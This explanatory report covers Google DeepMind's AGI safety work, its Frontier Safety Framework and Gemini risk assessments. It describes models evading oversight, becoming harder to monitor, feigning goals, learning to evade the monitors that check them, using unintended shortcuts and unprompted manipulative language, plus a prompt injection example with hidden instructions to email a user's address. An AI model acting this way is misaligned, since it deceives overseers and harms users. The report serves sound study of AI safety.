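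Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Greenblatt and Pachocki had both co-written the 2025 position paper. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pachocki also said the depth of OpenAI's models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The paper's own figures for models with downloadable weights show that depth has grown slowly in recent years.

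Sheffield and colleagues also propose a stricter version of ASAT's measure. A point counts as readable only if its outputs are ordinary tokens whose meaning comes from pretraining. A sum of several tokens' vectors fed back into the model doesn't qualify, so DiffusionGemma's blended vectors would probably count as opaque, however easy they are to translate into words. The strict rule is easier to enforce because it leaves less to judgement, but it could also rule out designs that people can monitor.

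The strongest evidence against a long period of monitorability comes from existing model designs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models pretrained to predict text better could also solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make them better at controlling what they wrote. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also found a strong correlation between better text prediction and the ability to work without written reasoning.

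This is a problem for Shah's estimate because opaque serial depth counts steps, not how much a model achieves in each one. A model could keep the same depth and still write in readable English, but need to write less. His estimate could still be right, since the hardest tasks may require written reasoning for years, but monitors will probably be able to cover fewer tasks well before the method fails completely. If it does fail, Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on AI control, the second line of defence in ASAT's plan.

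### Learning about an agent from its behavior

ASAT's causal alignment researchers study how much people can learn about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions from experiments on its behavior. Such experiments would still be possible if the agent's reasoning became unreadable.

Some of this work comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group, a collaboration between researchers at GDM and several universities. Tom Everitt of GDM is a leading member. The group uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from an agent's decisions to the things they affect and on to its reward. Suppose an agent chooses posts for a website and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the agent has an incentive to change those opinions. The designers can remove that incentive by rewarding the agent for the clicks they predict from the user's original opinions.

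*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach to define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse running toward cheese will learn to turn left if that becomes the way to the cheese, but a ball rolling toward the cheese won't.

The area's main recent result is a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt. It says that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover this knowledge from its choices. The theorem assumes that:

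- The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent can see its state completely.
- The agent has at least two possible actions and can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent can pursue goals made up of many steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. It may therefore make mistakes, as long as δ is less than 1.

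The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability, and the agent has to pull it 100 times. It chooses between two goals, "the door opens at most k times" and "the door opens more than k times", and its first move shows its choice. An observer repeats the offer for different values of k. If the true probability is 70%, a perfect agent picks "more than k" when k is small and switches at about 70. Dividing the switching point by 100 gives the probability.

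The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it always responds to the same offer in the same way and is at least half as likely to succeed as the best agent. It must still switch somewhere between 68 and 72, because outside that range the wrong bet is less than half as likely to succeed as the right one. For goals of n steps, the error in the estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state gives a complete model of the environment.

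The theorem does not show that the agent stores this model in any particular place or consults it when it acts. It also does not apply to agents that are good only at one-step goals, whose behavior need not reveal these probabilities. Its assumptions do not describe real AI agents exactly, because those agents see only part of a world that keeps changing.

For safety, the biggest limitation of inferring an agent's beliefs from its bets is that the observer has to know the agent's goals. The same obstacle makes deception detectors hard to validate. If an AI only pretends to pursue the goals it is given, its bets may reveal little about what it believes.

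Other work tests how strongly models pursue the goals they are given. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measured how well models from GDM, OpenAI and Anthropic did on the separate parts of a task, and used the results to predict how well they should do on the whole task. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only moderately.

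## How does the Frontier Safety Framework work, and who carries it out?

ASAT's tests reduce risk only if Google acts on the results, and the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is the company's procedure for doing so. It grew out of tests that ASAT ran on the first Gemini models and published in early 2024. The tests measured how well a model could persuade and deceive people, attack computer systems, copy itself to other machines and reason about its own situation. The results helped Google understand what Gemini could do, but they didn't provide a rule for when a model would be too dangerous to release without extra protection. GDM published its first attempt at such a rule in May 2024.

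### Levels, tests and protections

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (2026), covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the automation of AI research, which it groups with misalignment. In each area, Google identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. Those abilities define a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The framework has five CCLs.

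| Critical Capability Level | A model reaches it when it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with harm on the same scale | Level 2+ |
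| AI research acceleration 1 | has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
| AI research automation 1 | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

"Uplift" means help beyond what someone could get without generative AI. The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organization, for how well a company protects a model's weights. Protecting the weights matters because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. Google added level 2+, which combines RAND's level 2 with defenses such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups. Level 3 can include measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 can include isolating the weights.

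A new frontier model goes through the following steps:

1. Google runs early-warning tests before it first releases the model outside the company. It gives the model tools and extra computing power, because attackers would do the same.
2. It compares the results with an alert threshold. This sits a little below the CCL, so that a later model does not reach the CCL before anyone has tested again.
3. If the model crosses the alert threshold, experts study how close it is to the CCL, and Google draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds protections. If the model is still far from the CCL, Google may move the alert threshold instead.
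4. If the model reaches the CCL, Google develops safeguards, attacks them to see whether they hold, and writes a safety case.
5. A "governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may release the model only after that.
6. Google watches for misuse after the release and revises its assessment if something goes wrong.

For later versions of the same model, Google first runs a simpler check, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier judgement. The governance function can also waive the assessment for small releases to trusted testers.

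When Google needs safeguards depends on the risk. For misuse, it needs them before releasing a model to outsiders. For AI research and misalignment, it also needs them before risky internal uses, such as automating AI research, because a misaligned model could cause harm without being released. Google can continue developing a model without deployment safeguards, as long as it judges the security of the weights to be adequate.

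In the framework, Google DeepMind states what has to be decided but does not identify the governance function that decides it. It describes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with a route for escalating disagreements, and Google has councils that review launches.

### Four versions in two years

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | First CCLs |
| 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Clearer protections for each level; a section on misalignment |
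| 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Harmful manipulation; more weight on real-world harm |
| 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels; security level 2+; a governance section |

In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented version 1.0 as a way to prepare for risks beyond those of existing models. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024).

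Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, which Shah and Farquhar say made Google the first company with a section on misalignment in such a policy. They distinguish misalignment from the ability to act autonomously or automate AI research, which other companies' policies already covered. A model can be very capable of independent work without being misaligned. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced this version, it also said it aimed to tell governments about any model that reached a CCL and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

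*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0, which added manipulation as a risk and changed how Google judged the other risks. Google began assessing how much additional harm a model would probably cause in the real world, whereas earlier assessments had mainly considered what the model could do in isolation.

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe. The weapons TCL, for instance, covers a model that creates a material risk of smaller CBRN attacks. Google still assesses the remaining risk when a model reaches a TCL, but it doesn't have to write a safety case.

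The other TCL's definition comes almost word for word from a former CCL. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had a CCL for models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google could not rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. Google has removed a stricter level, for models that could do this even while Google monitored their reasoning. The change looks like a weakening because a model that reaches the level no longer needs a safety case, although Google had called the old misalignment levels exploratory and attached no rule to them for accepting or rejecting the risk. A model that reaches the new TCL must go through periodic risk assessments, which cover internal use, and Google must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if the risk is otherwise unacceptable.

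Version 3.1 is the latest on Google DeepMind's list of versions. Google issued no press release for it and instead updated the previous September's announcement. The advertising trade site PPC Land did not cover the new security level and the tracked levels until late September 2026, in Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the cyber level

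Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the procedure is applied. It uses version 3.0 of the framework, but both versions define the cyber CCL the same way. A model reaches that level if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

Nobody can measure that directly, so Google estimates how much cheaper a model would make an attack. Its researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. They asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $400,000 to find and exploit a weakness. If a model does half of that work almost for free, the attack becomes about 20% cheaper and more groups can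 afford it.

Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard challenges, each covering one skill that such attacks require, like writing a program to exploit a known flaw. Gemini had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success to pass it. Allowing this many attempts makes the test sensitive. A model that succeeds on 3% of its attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 75 attempts (1 − 0.97⁷⁵), compared with 26% in the ten attempts that some earlier models got.

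Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed the alert threshold. It used unintended shortcuts in two of them, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools and more steps per attempt, so the increase doesn't reflect improvement in the model alone.

Google had expected models to outgrow these challenges and had commissioned 13 harder ones, which simulate complete multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. Outside testers found it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but did worse on hard ones. Google's experts concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, and Google kept its cyber protections in place as a precaution.

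The zero out of 13 is weaker evidence than it looks, because by Google's own reasoning a model can make attacks much cheaper without being able to complete one alone. The report also gives no figures for how far Gemini got in each simulated attack, so the conclusion depends heavily on the experts' judgement. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

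### The rest of the Gemini 3 Pro assessment

| Area | Main result | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate information, but too little that was new or detailed enough to act on | Not crossed | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard challenges; 0 of 13 complete attacks | Crossed | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than flashcards, but not than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not crossed | Not reached |
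| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks | Not crossed | Not reached |

Google tested whether Gemini could help people with weapons, using multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and experts who tried to extract useful help for each stage of an attack, one at a time. The experts compared Gemini's answers with what they could find on the web. Gemini mostly saved time by summarizing public information. Outside testers agreed, and found that it sometimes hindered people without technical training. Other outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second of four grades.

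Written tests like these don't measure the practical skill needed for laboratory work, so Google also considered early results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories. In the trial, novices did biological laboratory work using either AI models or the internet alone. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, and the report contains no figures from the trial.

The CBRN result also depends heavily on where Google sets its thresholds. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the CBRN alert threshold, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro scored notably better on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting, yet it fell below the threshold. Google says version 3.0 of the framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, since a model can answer biology questions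 well without being able to help someone build a weapon. But outsiders can't check the new calibration, and the newer model looked safer partly because the measure had changed. Google still kept its CBRN protections in place.

To test manipulation, Google recruited 610 people in Britain. Some talked with a chatbot that was told to win them over to a position and given manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers compared people's opinions before and after, and recorded whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures but did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative language more often than the older model, even when nobody had asked it to persuade anyone.

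Google tested AI research ability with five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that take a skilled person several hours. Gemini had 16 attempts of up to two hours at each task, and for most tasks the best attempt counted. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the scores of the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and was about level with them on the others. Its overall score was still far below the alert threshold. Google reasons that a model doing poorly on these narrow tasks is unlikely to be speeding up AI research as a whole.

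Google and outside evaluators also tested whether Gemini could act against its developers unnoticed, and judged it not yet capable enough to cause severe harm that way. Monitors need readable reasoning to catch such behavior, so Google evaluated Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning with a measure that Emmons and colleagues developed. Google found 99.98% of the samples comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the answer. Training had rewarded the model for shorter reasoning, but with minor exceptions Google calculated the other rewards without looking at the reasoning.

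Google launched the model with filters on prompts and post-training against harmful answers, and internal and external red teams tried to break these protections. Gemini was supposed to refuse concrete help with an attack but still answer general questions, explain textbook material and analyze published software flaws for defenders. Google also listed measures to protect the weights, such as access controls and threat detection, but did not state which RAND level they met. It approved the launch through what it called its "internal decision making processes".

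### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's newest model has gone through a broader assessment. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, and Google initially gave it only to selected cyber defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Kavukcuoglu announced the general release on October 13.

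Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. It covers both the tracked and the critical levels, and reports separately on how well the misuse safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Its chapter on loss of control combines AI research, misalignment and an assessment of the model's behavior. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. A year earlier, Google had treated a low score on five research tasks as sufficient evidence on this question.

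*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the model's general release, presented Google's approach to its safety and security. Dragan, who took charge of the AI Safety and Alignment organization in 2024, was therefore still speaking for Google on Gemini's safety in October 2026.

### From one team to many

When Google published version 1.0, ASAT did much of the work itself. By July 2026 the work had spread to "a huge number of teams across Google", in Shah and Farquhar's words. The Gemini 3 Pro report partly shows how the work was divided. ASAT supplied the misalignment evaluations and the research behind the grading of written reasoning. Partner teams developed the methods for testing manipulation and cyberattacks, and GDM's cybersecurity team checked the outside testers' cyber results against Google's own. A GDM ethics committee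 made up of outside academics approved the manipulation study.

ASAT still drives the internal governance of severe risks and carries out risk assessments with these partners. It has a smaller role in building protections, though it has contributed some work, such as the probes for Gemini.

The team also develops ways to measure things that are hard to define. Shah and Farquhar argue that even a rough number can let a company cheaply and openly make a decision that would otherwise need a panel of experts. Their main example is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that ASAT members wrote with Epoch AI and that now underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index.

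The paper addresses a practical problem. Developers test different models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop being useful once every model does well on them. The method places models and benchmarks on one scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. If a model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, the benchmarks' difficulties are 2 points apart. If a second model has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 73%, its capability is 1 point above that benchmark's difficulty, so it is 1 point behind the first model. Enough overlaps like this can make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common, even if they were released years apart.

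ASAT mainly wanted an indicator of whether AI progress was accelerating, which fits the framework well because Google defines one of its CCLs by comparing the speed of AI progress with its historical rate. Shah and Farquhar have also used the measure to decide which models most need an assessment. It is better suited to that decision than to the assessment itself, since a single number for general ability can fail to show that a model is unusually good at one dangerous thing.

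### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google had released it without a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests. Critics said this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google then published a six-page model card. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information about safety testing "meager". A Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had broken its commitments, and that a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version became fully available. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* model card, the company's policy is to publish one detailed report for each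 family of models. In that card, Google also changed the March version's label from preview to "Experimental".

People were already using the model, and its label did not reduce what it could do for an attacker, though the reply has some merit if a promise to report on a model applies only to finished products. Gemini 2.5 Pro also turned out to be one of the first two models to cross Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, so the missing information concerned a risk that Google took seriously. The framework would not have prevented the delay, because even in version 3.1 Google promises to assess a model before release but not to publish the assessment by any date.

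Google has reported more quickly since then. It published the results for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model, and the Gemini 4 Argon report in the month of that model's general release.

### Objections to the framework itself

Version 1.0 bound Google to very little, because it described levels and kinds of protection without clearly committing the company to a particular protection at a particular level. Shah and Farquhar partly concede this when they praise version 2.0 for adding "substantially more clarity" on that point. Shah is also skeptical of firm safety commitments in general.

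Google keeps much of its flexibility under the framework. The security levels are only recommendations, and Google may decide that weaker security is adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It may also decide that the benefits of releasing a model's weights publicly outweigh the risks. When judging whether a release is safe enough, it may consider whether a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help with fewer safeguards.

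That last consideration makes sense for a single release, since an attacker who can already use the rival's model gains little from Google's. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges the problem, arguing that its protections will help society only if all the relevant companies adopt similar ones, but it does not promise to keep to the stricter standard if they don't.

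*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the 2026 update an improvement, especially the tracked levels and the higher security standard. It also calls the new governance section thin and objects that Google still relies on its own judgement with little accountability to anyone else. Google admits in the framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is young. However, the framework does not say who makes these judgements, and the state of the science does not explain that omission.

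ASAT's best argument for the framework is that Google acted before it had to. By November 2025, no Gemini model had reached a CCL, but Google's products already had protections against cyber and CBRN misuse. Shah and Farquhar believe that the framework played a key role in this by keeping Google alert to severe risks. They are judging their own work, but the protections are real, and their timing would be hard to explain if the framework were only vague promises.

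Independent testing could make up for some of the missing accountability. Google let specialist groups test a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro with methods of their own choosing, but it did not name them. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that this left no way to tell whether the testers were trustworthy, and that known testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts at launch. Anthropic has been more open about its testers. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' testing, names several of the outside organizations behind Anthropic's biology tests, including SecureBio and Faculty.

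## Which other Google bodies share responsibility for AI safety?

While ASAT works on severe risks, other groups write the rules for Google's products, test those products for everyday harms, protect the company's systems and approve each new model. Some belong to GDM and others serve the whole company. Google replaced GDM's chief executive in August 2026 and planned further changes for early September, so earlier evidence about any of these groups may be out of date.

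| Body | Place in the company | Task | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | GDM | Reviews GDM's work against Google's AI Principles | March 2026 |
| AGI Safety Council | GDM | Recommends protections against extreme risks | March 2026 |
| Launch Review forum | GDM | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
| AI responsibility team | GDM, with a planned move to global affairs | Tests for weapons risks; studies effects on users | August 2026 |
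| Trust and Safety | Google | Tests models and products for harmful content and behavior | February 2026 |
| Security teams | GDM and Google | Protect model weights and products | April 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Google and Alphabet | Advises managers and the board on AGI | February 2026 |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Alphabet's board | Oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks | April 2026 |

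There is no public sign that Google has abolished any of these bodies, but only the evidence on the AI responsibility team postdates the change of leadership.

### The councils and the board

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is GDM's long-standing internal review group. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, GDM's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility. The council reviews GDM's research, projects and outside collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's short public statement of how it intends to develop AI. It also advises the teams whose work has the most impact.

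Specialist staff provide some of the council's information. In an undated job advertisement, Google DeepMind sought an Emerging Impacts Manager to work out what its research might lead to, assess the safety and real-world effects of its models, and share the analysis with the council. These duties cover many more kinds of problem than ASAT's work does. For example, a project that uses hospital records could raise serious privacy questions without any risk of the severe harm that ASAT studies.

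The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, does work closer to ASAT's. Its task is to protect GDM's work against extreme risks from future AGI. Google DeepMind (2025) says the council analyzes risks and best practices, recommends safety measures and works closely with the RSC. Legg was also ASAT's executive sponsor in early 2025 and co-wrote its strategy paper, so the council probably draws heavily on ASAT's research. Google has said little about whether GDM's teams have to follow the council's recommendations.

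The AGI Futures Council has a similar name but more senior members, who come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), its yearly report on responsible AI, says the council advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Besides safety, the council discusses ambitious science, international standards and how to spread the benefits of AI.

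These councils mostly advise. In the same account of its governance, Google says that GDM's Launch Review forum can approve a new model, but does not mention the RSC or the AGI Safety Council. This omission suggests that neither council has the final say on a launch. Google had probably not dissolved them, since GDM still listed both a month later.

Alphabet's board also oversees AI, though indirectly. In October 2025 it set up a Risk and Compliance Committee made up entirely of independent directors. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board's chair, John Hennessy, linked the change partly to the issues that generative AI raises. But Alphabet's summary of the committee's duties lists legal, policy, reputational and operational risks and does not single out AI.

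Some shareholders proposed that Alphabet's board formally oversee the company's AI strategy and policies. Their proposal appears in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry on a site where investors coordinate their campaigns. The investors objected that Alphabet had amended two committee charters in October 2025 to remove oversight of civil and human rights, a formal duty since 2020. They argued that this left an accountability gap just as Alphabet was spending more than $75 billion in a year, largely on AI. The board recommended voting against every shareholder proposal at the June 2026 annual meeting.

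### The AI Principles and their revision

Google adopted the AI Principles in 2018, after a backlash against Project Maven, a contract to supply the Pentagon with AI. The principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. A central group called Responsible Innovation reviewed projects against the principles.

In 2019, Google also announced an external advisory council on the responsible use of AI, but dissolved it ten days later, TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council* reported. Since then, Google has relied mainly on its own employees to interpret the principles. Responsible Innovation does not appear among the governance forums that Google described in February 2026. Google now relies on central expert reviews and product-specific forums for new applications.

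In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. The revised principles still refer to international law and human rights but no longer list uses of AI that Google rules out. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on it. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that the decision angered many engineers, who thought Google was backing away from its ethical assurances.

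The change matters because the RSC judges projects against the principles. Under the 2018 text, a reviewer could reject a weapons project by pointing to the ban. Now the reviewer has to argue that the project's risks are too great for its benefits, which a determined manager can dispute much more easily. Google (2025) also said the principles inform its more specific policies, including the Frontier Safety Framework, so changing them can affect decisions outside the council.

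Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not replace the pledge. Version 3.1 defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a released or stolen model, which leaves out a government that buys access to Gemini lawfully, as the Pentagon did in 2026. ASAT's tests can help Google decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without protections, but they were not designed to show whether Google should sell it to an army.

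### Responsible AI and Trust and Safety

Google's research on AI ethics has moved several times. In February 2021, two months after Timnit Gebru's departure, Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Grant and Bass (2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*) described this as an attempt to stabilize the groups working on ethics research and products. The teams stayed in Google Research when Google created Google DeepMind in 2023.

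In April 2024, Pichai announced in a staff memo, *Building for our AI future*, that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join GDM "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams, which he did not name, into its central Trust and Safety organization. Pichai expected the two moves to make it clearer who was accountable at each stage of development. He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more spending on red teaming.

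The timing suggests that a failure in Gemini was one reason for the changes. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported them alongside the recent incident in which Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of people and Google paused the feature. Pichai had called the images "completely unacceptable". A fault like that starts in the model but becomes a problem in a product, so teams that only study models or only police products can miss it.

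Trust and Safety now does much of the testing for everyday harms, such as dangerous instructions, sexual content and risks to children. Its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents. People run these exercises without a fixed script to find problems that standard tests miss, and automated attacks supplement their work.

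Google also created a Novel AI Testing team for new kinds of system, including agents and assistants that draw on a user's personal data. Testing an agent on the live internet could harm real people, so Google built a sandbox that imitates online services and known attacks. In February 2026 it was introducing "Buddy Agents", which watch the agent under test, keep a log and check whether it follows the rules as it works.

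ASAT has built similar monitors for the AI agents that Google staff use. It uses them to look for misalignment, while Trust and Safety mostly checks whether a product breaks Google's policies when someone attacks or misuses it, though the same log could serve both purposes.

### The security teams

Google's security engineers protect its models, including the weights, for which the Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels. Google checks its defenses partly through penetration testing, in which authorized testers try to break in. Security staff also help make the policy. Four Flynn, then head of security at Google DeepMind, announced version 3.0 of the framework in September 2025 with Helen King, who headed responsibility, and Anca Dragan, who headed AI safety and alignment.

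Security engineers also protect products, sometimes with methods close to ASAT's. Google's Chrome browser can use Gemini as an agent to carry out tasks on the web. The main danger is indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to buy a kettle, and a customer review might contain hidden instructions to email the user's address to a stranger.

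Google gave Chrome several defenses against this:

- A classifier checks each page for hidden instructions.
- The agent can use data only from sites related to its task.
- A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that do not fit what the user wanted. It should block the email, since buying a kettle does not require one.
- The user has to confirm sensitive actions, such as payments and social media posts.

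Like Chrome's safeguards, ASAT's second line of defence limits a model's access and has another system check its actions. Chrome's engineers expect attacks to come from web pages, but ASAT has to allow for the model itself being the adversary. A veto can stop a harmful action in either case, but a misaligned agent might learn to evade the system checking it. Success against hostile web pages is therefore limited evidence of protection against a hostile model.

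### The AI responsibility team's move to global affairs

In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move GDM's AI responsibility team, roughly 90 people, into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Kent Walker was the division's president, according to Google's *Featured authors* page. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter item, credits the story to Erin Woo, who had seen the internal email announcing the change.

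The team is separate from ASAT. It tests models for CBRN risks and studies how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically. None of the accounts of the move mention ASAT, and Google was advertising ASAT jobs under the DeepMind name that same month. The two teams' work overlaps on CBRN weapons, which the Frontier Safety Framework also covers.

*Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by the whistleblower campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, gives a fuller summary of the Journal's report. Team members feared that the move would compromise their independence and make it harder to detect threats. They expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, so they would have more trouble deciding which research questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in GDM, but Google refused. The company denied that its safety work would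 suffer, saying that many teams worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

The fear of losing access is reasonable, because testers need early versions of a model and it helps them to know how the developers trained it. If they learn about a new ability just before launch, they may not have time to design a test for it. Google's reply does not address this, since moving a team closer to other responsibility teams can also move it further from the developers. In 2024 Pichai had justified the transfer into GDM by the need to be near the people who build models.

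The effect on independence is harder to judge. Inside GDM, the testers belonged to the same laboratory that wanted to release the models, a conflict of interest that companies often avoid by separating auditors from the people they audit. But global affairs also has an interest in the results, because its staff have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe. Testers who report a serious weapons risk could cause trouble for their new division as well as their old one. Their independence will depend on arrangements such as who can edit their findings and whether they can take a concern directly to the Launch Review forum. Google has not explained these arrangements publicly.

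DIGITIMES reported that the transfer was part of a wider reorganization in early September. There seems to be no public confirmation that it went ahead, and no report that Google cancelled it. Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon shows the company was still assessing severe risks, but staff may have done much of that testing before September.

It is also unclear whether the team descends from the Responsible AI teams that Pichai moved into GDM in 2024. Its name and its research on chatbot users are consistent with that origin. Its weapons testing is less so, because GDM was already testing models for dangerous capabilities and had its own responsibility staff. The 90 people may well include both groups. The move may also affect the RSC, GDM's main review council, which King co-chaired as vice-president for responsibility. If King's staff were among those who moved, the council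 may now depend on advice from another division.

### From a new Gemini to its release

Google has not published a complete list of the steps a model goes through, but its general descriptions of its procedures and its documents on Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, are enough to reconstruct them reasonably well. Some of the steps overlap.

1. GDM staff work out how the model could contribute to severe harm. For CBRN weapons, they used published research, case studies, surveys of experts and the judgement of Google's own specialists. Google DeepMind called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain, because there is little historical data, but used them to decide which scenarios mattered most.
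2. Developers train the model to follow Google's content policies, and add filters that work outside the model. They run development evaluations along the way to see whether it is improving.
3. People outside the development team run assurance evaluations, which inform decisions about release. Google told Fortune that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through both kinds of evaluation before its launch.
4. Red teams attack the model and its safeguards.
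5. ASAT and its partner teams assess the model under the Frontier Safety Framework. The AI responsibility team's weapons tests belong here. Outside organizations also test the model.
6. A "governance function" decides whether any severe risk that remains is acceptable.
7. GDM's Launch Review forum approves the release.
8. Google publishes a model card and a report on severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) included more information about the model than earlier cards had.
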